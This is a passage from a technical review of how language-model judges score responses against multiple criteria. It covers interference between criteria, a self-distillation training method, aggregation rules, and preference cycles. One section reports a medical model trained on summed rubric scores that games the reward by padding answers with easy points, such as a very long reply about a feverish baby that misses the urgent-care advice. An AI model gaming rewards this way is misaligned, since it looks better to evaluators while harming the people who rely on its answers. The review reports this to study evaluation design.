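Scoring each of two responses on all the criteria in one call, and repeating this for three orders of the criteria, takes six calls. With three criteria, scoring each criterion separately also takes six calls and leaves no list to reorder, so averaging over three orders saves calls only when there are more than three criteria.

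### Criterion order in pairwise comparisons

Nobody seems to have tested whether reordering the criteria changes a judge's verdicts when it compares two responses. In the closest experiment, from *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), eight model configurations chose between two options described by four attributes. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute.

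The researchers presented each problem with the attributes in two orders and the options in both orders, and sampled each prompt three times, which gave twelve replies per problem. On average, two replies to the same problem chose the same option 73% of the time. A split of ten replies to two would give 70%. The choices were therefore fairly stable, but the analysis doesn't separate the effect of attribute order from those of option order and random sampling. The prompt also stated the level of every attribute, whereas a judge comparing two responses has to assess their qualities itself.

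If a criterion's position in the list makes the judge stricter, that should affect both responses in a pairwise comparison about equally. But an earlier verdict could still influence a later one. If accuracy comes first and the short plan wins on it, the judge may lean towards the short plan on completeness too. With completeness first, the long plan may instead win on that and gain an advantage on accuracy. To test this, a researcher could show the judge each pair in every combination of criterion order and response order (6 × 2 = 12 prompts for three criteria), and repeat some prompts unchanged to measure random variation.

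## Does a verdict change when other criteria are added to the prompt?

The choice of criteria in a judge's prompt, like their order, can change the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* calls this effect "rubric interference", using "rubric" to mean a single criterion. It tests Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3, all open-weight models, as judges that score one response at a time.

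The researchers used three datasets. HealthBench contains medical conversations judged on criteria that are either met or not met, and this study used at most ten criteria per conversation. ResearchQA contains scientific questions with up to eight criteria each, and FLASK contains general requests with three each. Both are scored on five-point scales. The test set was a tenth of each dataset (50 medical conversations, 100 scientific questions and 174 general requests).

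### Four changes to the list

The researchers keep the response fixed and change the list of criteria in four ways:

- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in a joint call.
- Subsetting compares verdicts from a small set of criteria with verdicts from a larger set that contains it.
- Reordering presents the same set in five random orders.
- Noise injection adds criteria written for unrelated conversations.

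The paper reports no results for subsetting. The table lists Qwen3-32B's results on the other three, with agreement per criterion first and exact match second.

| Change | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to a joint call | 88.7%, 36% | 72.0%, 25% | 70.1%, 41% |
| New order | 90.0%, 42% | 74.0%, 22% | 70.3%, 45% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2%, 42% | 72.6%, 20% | 69.4%, 43% |

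All three changes altered about the same share of verdicts. Reordering the criteria, which adds none, had nearly as much effect as adding up to nine, and Xu and colleagues also found that order alone shifts scores. Much of the interference may therefore come from a general sensitivity to the prompt. If two scores are almost equally likely, any edit might change which one the judge gives.

In one FLASK example, the judge's analysis changed along with its score. A model had to name a term from its definition, and answered "business ethics management" without citing a source. When Qwen3-14B judged factuality alone, it wrote that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation, and gave a 3. When it judged all the criteria together, it wrote that the response offered no factual evidence, and gave a 2. The comprehension score rose from 3 to 4, whereas a halo effect would have moved both scores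 in the same direction. Readability stayed at 4, so the total did not change.

### Why so few responses match on every criterion

Qwen3-32B's exact match of 36% on HealthBench is close to the 30% expected from independent disagreements on ten criteria. The researchers also ran joint calls on random subsets of the criteria, which allows a closer check:

| Criteria in the joint call | Agreement per criterion | Expected exact match | Actual exact match |
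|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37% | 35% |

On this dataset, the judge was about as consistent on each criterion when the prompt contained eight criteria as when it contained two. Exact match fell because each extra criterion added another chance of disagreement.

In ResearchQA, judges' joint scores generally differed more from their separate scores when the prompt contained more criteria. The average difference for Qwen3-32B was 0.20 points with two criteria, 0.34 with four and 0.36 with eight. All four judges deviated more with four criteria than with two, but the change from four to eight was smaller, and Llama's deviation fell slightly. The exact-match figures for eight criteria are all multiples of 1/37, so they probably come from just 37 questions.

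### How much is ordinary variation?

The 98% agreement of separate verdicts across random seeds is a weaker baseline than it seems. According to the paper, all evaluations used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so the seed should have almost no effect, and a verdict would repeat even if the model were nearly evenly split on it. The baseline also covers only separate calls, and joint calls may be less repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues judged each response five times, in seven of eight settings joint calls agreed with one another less than separate calls did.

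Rao and Callison-Burch provide better baselines, using three commercial judges and 529 verdicts on 106 texts. They ran the separate calls first. Eight days later, they repeated those calls and ran the joint calls, which they also repeated. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Joint calls repeated | Separate calls repeated after eight days | Separate calls to joint calls, eight days apart |
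|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 16.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.4% | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.1% | 19.6% | 22.9% |

Switching from separate to joint calls changed more verdicts than repeating the separate calls over the same eight days, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch instead use the repeated joint calls as the baseline and find an excess of 3.5 to 10.3 points, with all three confidence intervals above zero. That baseline doesn't account for any changes to the models' servers during those days. Both comparisons suggest that interference is real. But for Luna and DeepSeek, most of the disagreement between joint and separate calls would probably have occurred even without interference.

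### What this means for comparing two responses

Interference can change which of two separately scored responses wins. Suppose separate calls give the short Lisbon plan a total of 13 and the long plan 11. The short plan still wins if a joint call raises both totals by one point, but the long plan wins 13 to 12 if the joint call lowers the short plan's total by one and raises the long plan's by two. Shifts of this size are plausible, since Qwen3-32B's joint and separate totals on FLASK, which also has three criteria, differed by an average of 1.26 points.

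Some of the shift may be common to all responses, in which case it would cancel when they are compared. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's totals differed by 2.34 points on average. If changes on different criteria were unrelated and went up as often as down, we would expect about 1.8 points (0.8 × √7.5 × 0.83, where 7.5 is the average number of criteria, 0.83 is the root-mean-square change per criterion, and 0.8 converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference). The larger observed difference suggests the changes tend to go in the same direction. The interference study does not compare responses to the same question, so we can't tell how often the winner would change.

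Joint calls can also make responses tie. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, marked criteria as met more often in joint calls at every position in the list, with the largest increase in the early and middle parts. When this judge supplied the training reward for a model answering science questions, the share of response pairs with identical rewards rose from 26.3% with separate calls to 63.6% with joint calls. With the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as judge, it rose only from 28.9% to 35.9%. The separate and joint calls were used in different training runs, so they didn't score the same responses. Training depends on differences between rewards, so the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward.

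### Training a judge to treat criteria independently

The interference study proposes a training method called SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment), which uses the model's own behaviour in separate calls as the target for its joint calls. It needs no human labels and no stronger model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model being trained, called the student, receives a response with all its criteria in random order, sometimes with unrelated criteria added. It writes an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
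2. A program splits this output into one analysis per criterion and sets aside the verdicts and formatting.
3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. It computes the probabilities it would give to each next token at every point in the student's text.
4. A loss measures the gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities across the analyses. Training adjusts the student to reduce this gap.
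5. A second loss keeps the student's verdicts and formatting close to what the teacher would write with all the criteria in view. It has a weight of 0.4, so the total loss is L(analysis) + 0.4 × L(structure).
6. The teacher moves slightly towards the student. Its new weights are 0.999 times its old weights plus 0.001 times the student's.

Suppose the student has just praised the long plan's coverage and, in its accuracy analysis, assigns a 40% probability to the word "thorough". The teacher, whose prompt mentions only accuracy, assigns it 5%. Training then makes the student less likely to write it. The method never directly compares a joint verdict with a separate one, so any improvement in the verdicts must come from changes to the analyses.

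The teacher changes slowly so that the student's mistakes do not immediately become its own targets. After 1,000 steps, the original model would still make up 37% of the teacher (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The evidence for this speed is weak, since a teacher that moved ten times faster gave an exact match of 59% on ResearchQA, compared with 52% at the default speed. The second loss matters more, because without it the model stopped following the required output format within tens of steps.

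### Gains in consistency

The table gives agreement between joint and separate verdicts before and after training, followed by exact match, all in percent.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 → 87.4; 22 → 34 | 77.4 → 91.4; 22 → 59 | 72.0 → 81.0; 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 → 90.3; 34 → 38 | 76.8 → 90.0; 23 → 52 | 72.2 → 80.3; 41 → 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 88.1; 36 → 36 | 72.0 → 88.0; 25 → 42 | 70.1 → 83.6; 41 → 59 |
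| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3 → 83.0; 8 → 18 | 71.1 → 85.3; 12 → 34 | 60.9 → 72.2; 24 → 41 |

Exact match rose in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where exact match stayed at 36% and agreement per criterion fell slightly. The researchers suggest that this judge was already fairly consistent and that met/not-met verdicts give a coarser training signal than scores. The HealthBench figures are imprecise, since Qwen3-14B's rise from 34% to 38% is a difference of only two conversations.

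Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose, from 0.67 to 0.87 for Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA. The gain in consistency therefore doesn't seem to come simply from giving nearly every response the same score. Qwen3-8B's joint scores also no longer drifted further from its separate scores as criteria were added. The average difference was 0.08 points with two, four and eight criteria.

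The improvement partly carried over to other datasets. After Qwen3-14B was trained only on ResearchQA, its agreement rose from 72.2% to 82.0% on FLASK and from 87.4% to 89.0% on HealthBench, though exact match on HealthBench stayed at 34%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on its own separate analyses, joined into one reply, is simpler than SARA and made the judge about as consistent. Agreement on ResearchQA was 90.9%, compared with 90.0% for SARA. However, SARA changed the judge's verdicts less. In separate calls, the SARA-trained judge agreed with the original model on 92.5% of verdicts, compared with 89.2% for the fine-tuned judge.

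SARA also makes joint replies longer, which uses up some of the savings from making fewer calls. Qwen3-8B's average reply on HealthBench grew from 405 to 611 tokens.

### What changes inside the model

When a language model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much information it takes from that token. The researchers measured these weights in Qwen3-14B on ten ResearchQA samples. On average, the share of attention that the analysis of one criterion gave to its own earlier text rose from 62% before training to 81% after. The average share going to the analysis of any one other criterion fell from 3.9% to 1.4%. In the clearest case, the share that the second analysis gave to the first fell from 16.8% to 4.8%.

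The researchers think this causes the gains. It fits the idea that earlier analyses influence later ones, but attention weights alone don't show what caused a verdict. A stronger test would block attention between the analyses in the untrained model and check whether its verdicts become more consistent.

### Are separate verdicts the right target?

SARA assumes that a judge's separate verdicts are worth copying. It defends this by citing their 98% repeatability, but a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. It also compares the judges with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, and the table shows agreement before and after training.

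| Judge | Separate calls | Joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% → 70.6% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% → 80.6% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% → 82.3% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% → 70.0% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

Before training, both 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint calls than in separate ones. The other criteria apparently helped Qwen3-8B, and training it towards its separate verdicts lowered its agreement in joint calls by 4.2 points. This is at most 21 verdicts, since the test set has 50 conversations with no more than ten criteria each, but the paper's conclusion that agreement with GPT-4.1 was "preserved or improved" is wrong for this judge. Training raised Llama's agreement in joint calls above any level it had reached in separate calls, so copying the separate verdicts can't fully explain the gain.

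GPT-4.1 is also an uncertain reference, because the paper doesn't state whether the model judged the criteria jointly or separately, and either method could favour judges that use the same one.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support for separate calls. In this benchmark, judges decide whether a response meets one requirement of its instructions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet requirements. When the judges explained each verdict before giving it, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with joint calls, and Qwen2.5-32B's was 77.4% and 69.9%.

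However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favours separate calls. Four models, including GPT-4.1, first judged all the requirements jointly, and the researchers kept only the requirements on which they disagreed. The four models then judged each remaining requirement separately. If they all agreed, their verdict became the reference label, and these requirements formed the easier part of the benchmark. GPT-4.1's separate verdicts therefore helped set the labels in this part, where its separate calls beat its joint calls by 16 points. In the harder part, two other models set the labels after reading the four models' explanations, and GPT-4.1's advantage from separate calls shrank to 4 points. Qwen2.5-32B, which did not help set the labels, gained 11 points from separate calls in the easier part and 5 in the harder part.

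Separate calls probably improve accuracy on this kind of task, but by less than the headline figures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, separate calls were also more accurate in seven of eight settings, again with stronger models as the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch used human labels and found that neither separate nor joint calls were consistently more accurate. A judge's separate verdicts are therefore a reasonable training target for some judges and tasks, but anyone training a judge this way should first check that its separate verdicts are more accurate than its joint ones.

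The researchers acknowledge that SARA cannot distinguish helpful context from harmful interference, so it trains the judge to ignore both. A judge trained this way might miss the closed museum in the long Lisbon plan if it would have found the problem only by checking completeness.

### Judges that reason before answering

SARA works less well on models that reason at length before answering. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the same verdict in joint and separate calls on 76.5% of ResearchQA criteria in reasoning mode and 76.8% without it, so longer reasoning did not reduce interference in this test. SARA training raised agreement in reasoning mode to 81.7% and exact match from 22% to 29%, compared with 90.0% and 52% for the trained model without reasoning mode.

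Splitting the output by criterion is difficult because a reasoning model may discuss several criteria in one paragraph or return to an earlier one. The researchers assigned each criterion the first paragraph that mentioned it, which sometimes paired the wrong text with the teacher's single-criterion prompt. They suggest training the model to label the parts of its reasoning, but have not yet tested this.

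## Does the overall verdict follow from the verdicts on the criteria?

A language model can judge accuracy, completeness and brevity correctly and still name a winner that those verdicts don't support. The overall verdict also depends on aggregation, the rule for combining the verdicts on the criteria. The rule can be a formula fixed in advance, or the judge can weigh the criteria itself without stating how.

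### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose again that a judge scores the short Lisbon plan 5, 3 and 5 on accuracy, completeness and brevity, and the long plan 4, 5 and 2. The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Short plan | Long plan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 13 | 11 | short |
| Sum, brevity counts a quarter as much | 9.25 | 9.5 | long |
| Majority of criteria | 2 | 1 | short |
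| Strict priority, accuracy first | 5 | 4 | short |
| Strict priority, completeness first | 3 | 5 | long |

Under strict priority, the verdict depends on the most important criterion, and the next one matters only if the plans tie on the first. Under majority rule, the size of a lead doesn't matter, so the long plan's two-point lead on completeness counts no more than the short plan's one-point lead on accuracy. Under a sum, a large lead on one criterion can make up for losses on others.

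Some systems add up the scores but let essential criteria override the total. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted scores between 0 and 1, but sets the total to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. If accuracy is essential and the closed museum lowers the long plan's accuracy score to 0.4, the plan's total is zero even though it covers meals and transport.

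Papers set the weights in a weighted sum in different ways. *Rubrics as Rewards* labels each criterion essential, important or optional and gives it a weight of 1.0, 0.7 or 0.3 respectively. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) asks a model which criterion in each of several pairs matters more for a given request, then calculates the weights from the answers.

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the overall verdict. In the first row of the table, the short plan gains one point over the long plan on accuracy and three on brevity, so brevity accounts for most of the difference between their totals. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad responses by a wider margin on some criteria than on others, and the criteria with wide margins then dominate the sum. Turning each score into "met" or "not met" would equalise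 the margins, but it produces many ties.

### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

When the judge weighs the criteria itself, researchers can try to infer from its verdicts how it combines them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's. In a single call, the judge compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the task, and gave an overall verdict. Every verdict used the same five levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

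The researchers then predicted the overall verdict o from the five criterion verdicts f₁ to f₅ with a linear regression:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

The regression finds the weights β that minimize the errors ε. The explained share of the variance, R², is 1 minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the overall verdicts. If the overall verdicts have a variance of 2 and the errors a variance of 0.5, the criteria explain 75% of the variance. A second, polynomial regression added the square of each criterion verdict and the product of each pair, in case the judge combines the criteria nonlinearly.

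| Judge | Explained, linear | Explained, polynomial | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

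The paper also reports that a linear fit explains as little as 6.8% of the variance for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whereas the unexplained shares come from the polynomial fit.

### Why a sound judge can leave variance unexplained

The prompt told the judge to use only the listed criteria, so other considerations can't justify a mismatch between its overall verdict and its verdicts on the criteria. Without that instruction, a judge might properly consider something the list leaves out, such as whether a travel plan suits a user who mentioned a wheelchair.

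However, the prompt also told the judge to weight the criteria differently for different tasks, and the regression fits one set of weights to all of them. Suppose a judge's overall verdict equals its correctness verdict on half the requests and its style verdict on the other half, and the two verdicts are uncorrelated and equally variable. The best-fitting weights are then 0.5 for each criterion, and they explain only 50% of the variance in the overall verdict, even though the judge followed its instructions perfectly. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reuses the measure and treats the unexplained share as "implicit bias". This example shows that interpretation is too strong.

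Weights that vary between requests can't easily explain the overall verdicts DeepSeek-R1-32B gave without reasoning. Even if a judge divided the requests equally among five uncorrelated criteria and followed only one criterion on each request, a single set of weights would still explain 20% of the variation in its overall verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was at most 12.6%.

In the settings without reasoning, 13% to 21% of DeepSeek's criterion verdicts were also missing. A program couldn't find them in the replies, so it recorded "no preference" instead. If these blanks replaced otherwise good verdicts at random, they would reduce the explained share by about a fifth at most, so they can't explain the result alone. But a judge that often fails to write its verdicts in the required form may have trouble with the task in general.

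The criteria were also highly correlated, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. If correctness and completeness nearly always get the same verdict, weights of 1 and 0 predict the overall verdict about as well as weights of 0 and 1, so we can't tell from the data which the judge used. This makes the individual weights unreliable, but it doesn't inflate the unexplained share, because both sets of weights predict about equally well.

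High correlations between criteria should make the overall verdict easier to predict. In the example with correctness and style, a correlation of 0.93 between the two would raise the explained share from 50% to 96.5%. Criteria that agree this closely on single comparisons seem unlikely to explain so little of the overall verdict. The paper doesn't make it clear, but the correlations may instead describe the models' average scores. The models in that test ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, so the weakest probably did badly on everything. These differences between the models could produce much of the correlation, though a halo effect could add to it.

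Feuer and colleagues also had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The models' scores changed a lot, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that judging all the criteria together didn't cause the problems they found. The test doesn't establish this, because they report scores and rankings for it but not the unexplained variance or the correlations.

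The linear regression explained 99.8% of the variance in the benchmark's final Elo ratings. The researchers argue that the ratings hide the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over hundreds of requests would also cancel much of the variation that doesn't favour any particular model. The polynomial regression explained 100%, but this means little if it was fitted to a single set of models, because it has 21 adjustable numbers and no set had more than 12 models.

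### The weights judges apply

In an earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used the same benchmark and the same five criteria to examine which criteria carry the most weight. They correlated the evaluated models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

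These correlations don't show how much weight the judge gives each criterion. If good models write answers that are both correct and in good style, style will correlate with the overall score even for a judge that ignores style. The judge could also be basing its style verdict on its general impression of the answer.

The researchers therefore deliberately worsened one model's answers and measured how far its benchmark score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, and making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. This is better evidence that tone mattered, but the changes weren't equally extensive, since the sarcasm affected whole answers and each factual error only one statement. The judge may also have missed some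 of the errors rather than noticed them and given them little weight.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated these two possibilities with 21 open-weight judges, many of them much newer. The judges gave overall verdicts on 50,013 pairs of responses and compared the same pairs on 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, warmth and level of detail. They judged each attribute in separate calls, one for each order of the responses, and a verdict counted only if both orders agreed. The researchers then excluded two small judges with severe position bias. For each of the other 19, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability that the judge prefers response A from a weighted sum of its attribute verdicts.

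On average, the regression correctly predicted 82% of a judge's overall choices. It predicted 82.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, probably the model that did so badly on Arena-Hard Auto. If that model chose A and B equally often, this accuracy corresponds to explaining roughly 42% of the variance in its choices. This study used 87 attributes instead of five criteria, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the figure of 90% unexplained variance depends heavily on the test.

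Each judge had its own stable weights for the criteria. Fitting a judge's weights separately on two halves of the data gave an estimated reliability of at least 0.91, while the weights of two different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home workout plans was better overall, although all 19 found one plan more specific and all 18 with a stable verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

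Judges also differed in their verdicts on individual attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attributes on which each had given the same verdict in both orders, but agreement on factual accuracy across all 21 judges was only 64%. When verdicts that changed with the order were included, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% and 76.7%). Hidden weights therefore explain only part of the disagreement between judges.

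Listing criteria in the prompt gives limited control over how much weight a judge gives each one. Cao and colleagues put six important attributes into the prompts of four judges as a rubric. The judges' overall verdicts then matched the datasets' reference labels more often, but became harder to predict from their earlier attribute verdicts. The predictability of Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts fell from 77.1% to 74.2%. A formula that used the same six attributes, with weights fitted to the reference labels, matched those labels better than the rubric prompt did for three judges and equally well for the fourth. The formula had an advantage because the rubric didn't say how much each attribute should count.

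A judge may weigh attributes differently for each request, or treat a factual error as more serious when the response sounds confident, and a linear formula can't represent either.

### When a model learns from the verdict

These results favour explicit aggregation by a formula, because anyone can inspect the weights. But in the training experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards*, implicit aggregation by the judge produced the best models overall. The paper describes fixed sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

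*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a sum can fail. It reports training Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with several reward rules applied to the same criteria. Coverage is the trained model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

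| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When trained on the sum of the criterion scores, the model learned to collect points from easy criteria. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgent care, and is much easier to write. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model gave a response of nearly 11,000 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

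Grouping the criteria reduces this incentive. With three criteria worth one point each, meeting the easy one always earns one point if the points are summed. A grouped score awards the three points only when all three criteria are met. If the response has a 20% chance of meeting the hardest criterion and an independent 90% chance of meeting the remaining one, meeting the easy one adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54 points on average.

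The paper attributes the improvement to the rule alone. But the judge assessed each criterion separately under the sum and saw several at once under the other two rules, so some of the difference could come from interference between criteria. Neither alternative solved the problem, since every trained model in the table remained well below the untrained one on appropriateness.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a medical model. After 200 steps of training, explicit aggregation gave a score of 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 50.5 for implicit aggregation, but the answers grew to about twice the length. Adjusted for length, the scores were 3.8 for explicit aggregation and 31.9 for implicit. The report suggests that with implicit aggregation, the overall score stops rising once extra points in an answer no longer change the judge's impression, while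 with explicit aggregation, the sum rises with each one.

The rule for combining verdicts seems to matter less when no model is trained on the result. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their verdicts fixed and changed only how a formula weighted and grouped them. No version was consistently better. Often one response is better than another on most criteria, and then any sensible rule picks the same winner. But a model in training can learn to write the unusual responses on which the rules disagree.

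### How a majority can go round in circles

A majority of criteria has a flaw that appears only with three or more responses. Add a third Lisbon plan, a 100-word list that covers meals and transport but gets several opening times wrong. Suppose a judge ranks the plans like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | short plan | long plan | list |
| Completeness | long plan | list | short plan |
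| Brevity | list | short plan | long plan |

The short plan beats the long plan on accuracy and brevity. The long plan beats the list on accuracy and completeness. The list beats the short plan on completeness and brevity. Each plan loses to another by two criteria to one, so none wins overall, even though the judge made no mistake on any criterion. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters.

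Strict priority avoids such cycles as long as the rankings on each criterion are consistent. A weighted sum avoids them if each response has fixed scores, because the totals can then be ranked from highest to lowest. Scores from pairwise prompts may not be fixed, since a plan's completeness score can depend on which plan the judge sees beside it.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges' overall preferences are inconsistent in this way. For each request in AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, they had each judge compare answers from three models in pairs, and they averaged its preferences over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of requests when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% in both cases.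 Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes), so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance.

Position bias partly explains the cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the answers changed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of requests. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on requests where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the swap. The researchers suggest that a judge may use different hidden criteria for different pairs of answers. The Lisbon example shows that a judge could also produce a cycle while using the same three criteria for every pair. The experiment recorded only overall preferences, so its results don't show whether either happened.

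Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist of things to evaluate slightly reduced the cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

Cycles among the 20 models disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the requests, but the size of a win still depended on the opponent. When they ranked the models by win rate against a single baseline, trying each of the 20 as the baseline, only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

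Someone choosing the best of several answers to one request can't average in this way. Among the three Lisbon plans, the short plan beats the long plan, the long plan beats the list, and the list beats the short plan. In a knockout tournament, whichever plan sits out the first match therefore wins the final.

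## Does judging each criterion separately make preferences more stable?

Scoring each criterion separately and having a program add up the scores could give steadier preferences than asking a judge to pick a winner directly. If the judge's position bias favours the first response on accuracy and the second on completeness, part of the error cancels in the total. Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this kind in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*. Their main judge, Meta's open model LLaMA-2-70B-chat, is now several generations old, but the study compares joint and separate judging on the same response pairs.

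Branch-Solve-Merge works as follows:

1. Branch: the judge reads the user's question, but not the responses, and writes up to five criteria with a short description of each. For a question about a trip to Hawaii, these included relevance and clarity.
2. Solve: in a separate call for each criterion, the judge reads both responses and scores each from 1 to 5. The prompt tells it to ignore everything except that criterion.
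3. Merge: a program adds up each response's scores, and the higher total wins.
4. The judge scores everything again with the responses swapped. A response wins only if it has the higher total in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie.

With five criteria, each pair takes ten scoring calls plus writing the criteria, while asking for a winner in both orders takes two calls.

### Five ways to ask the same judge

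The main test used 300 pairs of answers to the writing questions in MT-Bench, half responding to an opening request and half to a follow-up. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-70B's verdict changed when the two answers switched places, and how often its final verdict matched a human vote.

| What the judge did | Verdict changed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Named the better response | 51.7% | 43% |
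| Wrote criteria and applied them all in one call | 43.0% | 43% |
| Named the better response several times, with a majority vote | 35.7% | 52% |
| Gave each response one overall score | 30.0% | 45% |
| Scored each criterion in a separate call | 17.3% | 55% |

The first column appears to include changes to and from a tie.

Separate calls did much better (17.3%) than one call with all the criteria (43.0%). Extra computation alone doesn't explain this, because the majority vote used as many samples as there were criteria and lowered the figure only to 35.7%. But separating the criteria may not explain the whole difference either, since the paper doesn't specify whether the judge in the single call picked the winner itself or a program added up its scores.

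Much of the improvement over the direct question came from asking for scores. Giving each response one overall score, with no list of criteria, cut the share of changed verdicts from 51.7% to 30.0%. Branch-Solve-Merge also uses scores, so 30.0% is the fairer baseline, and the method lowered that share by a further 12.7 percentage points. Most of this reduction came from follow-up questions, where changed verdicts fell from 61 to 30 of 150 pairs. On opening requests, they fell only from 29 to 22.

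The majority vote seems to have used the direct question, and a vote discards the size of each lead. A useful control would have been to average several overall scores, which might have closed some of the remaining gap without using any criteria.

Ties may also have contributed. In a smaller test on 100 writing pairs, Branch-Solve-Merge changed its verdict on 12% of pairs with scores from 1 to 5, and on 18% with scores from 1 to 10. A coarser scale makes equal totals more likely, and a pair that ties in both orders counts as stable. However, the difference is only six pairs, and the paper doesn't report tie rates.

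Steadier verdicts also raise agreement with people almost automatically here, because the researchers count every contradiction as a tie, which is wrong wherever people preferred one response. The size of the gain depends on how they count human votes. Agreement rose from 43% to 55% when they compared the judge with each person's vote, and from 48% to 53% when they compared it with the majority.

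Using more criteria made the judge's verdicts more stable but hardly more accurate. On the same 100 pairs, raising the maximum number of criteria from two to five cut the share of verdicts that changed from 22% to 12%, while agreement stayed between 50% and 53%. On the full set, averaging five samples of each criterion's scores cut the share of changed verdicts from 17.3% to 15.3%, but it required five times as many scoring calls and did not change agreement.

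### Other subjects and a stronger judge

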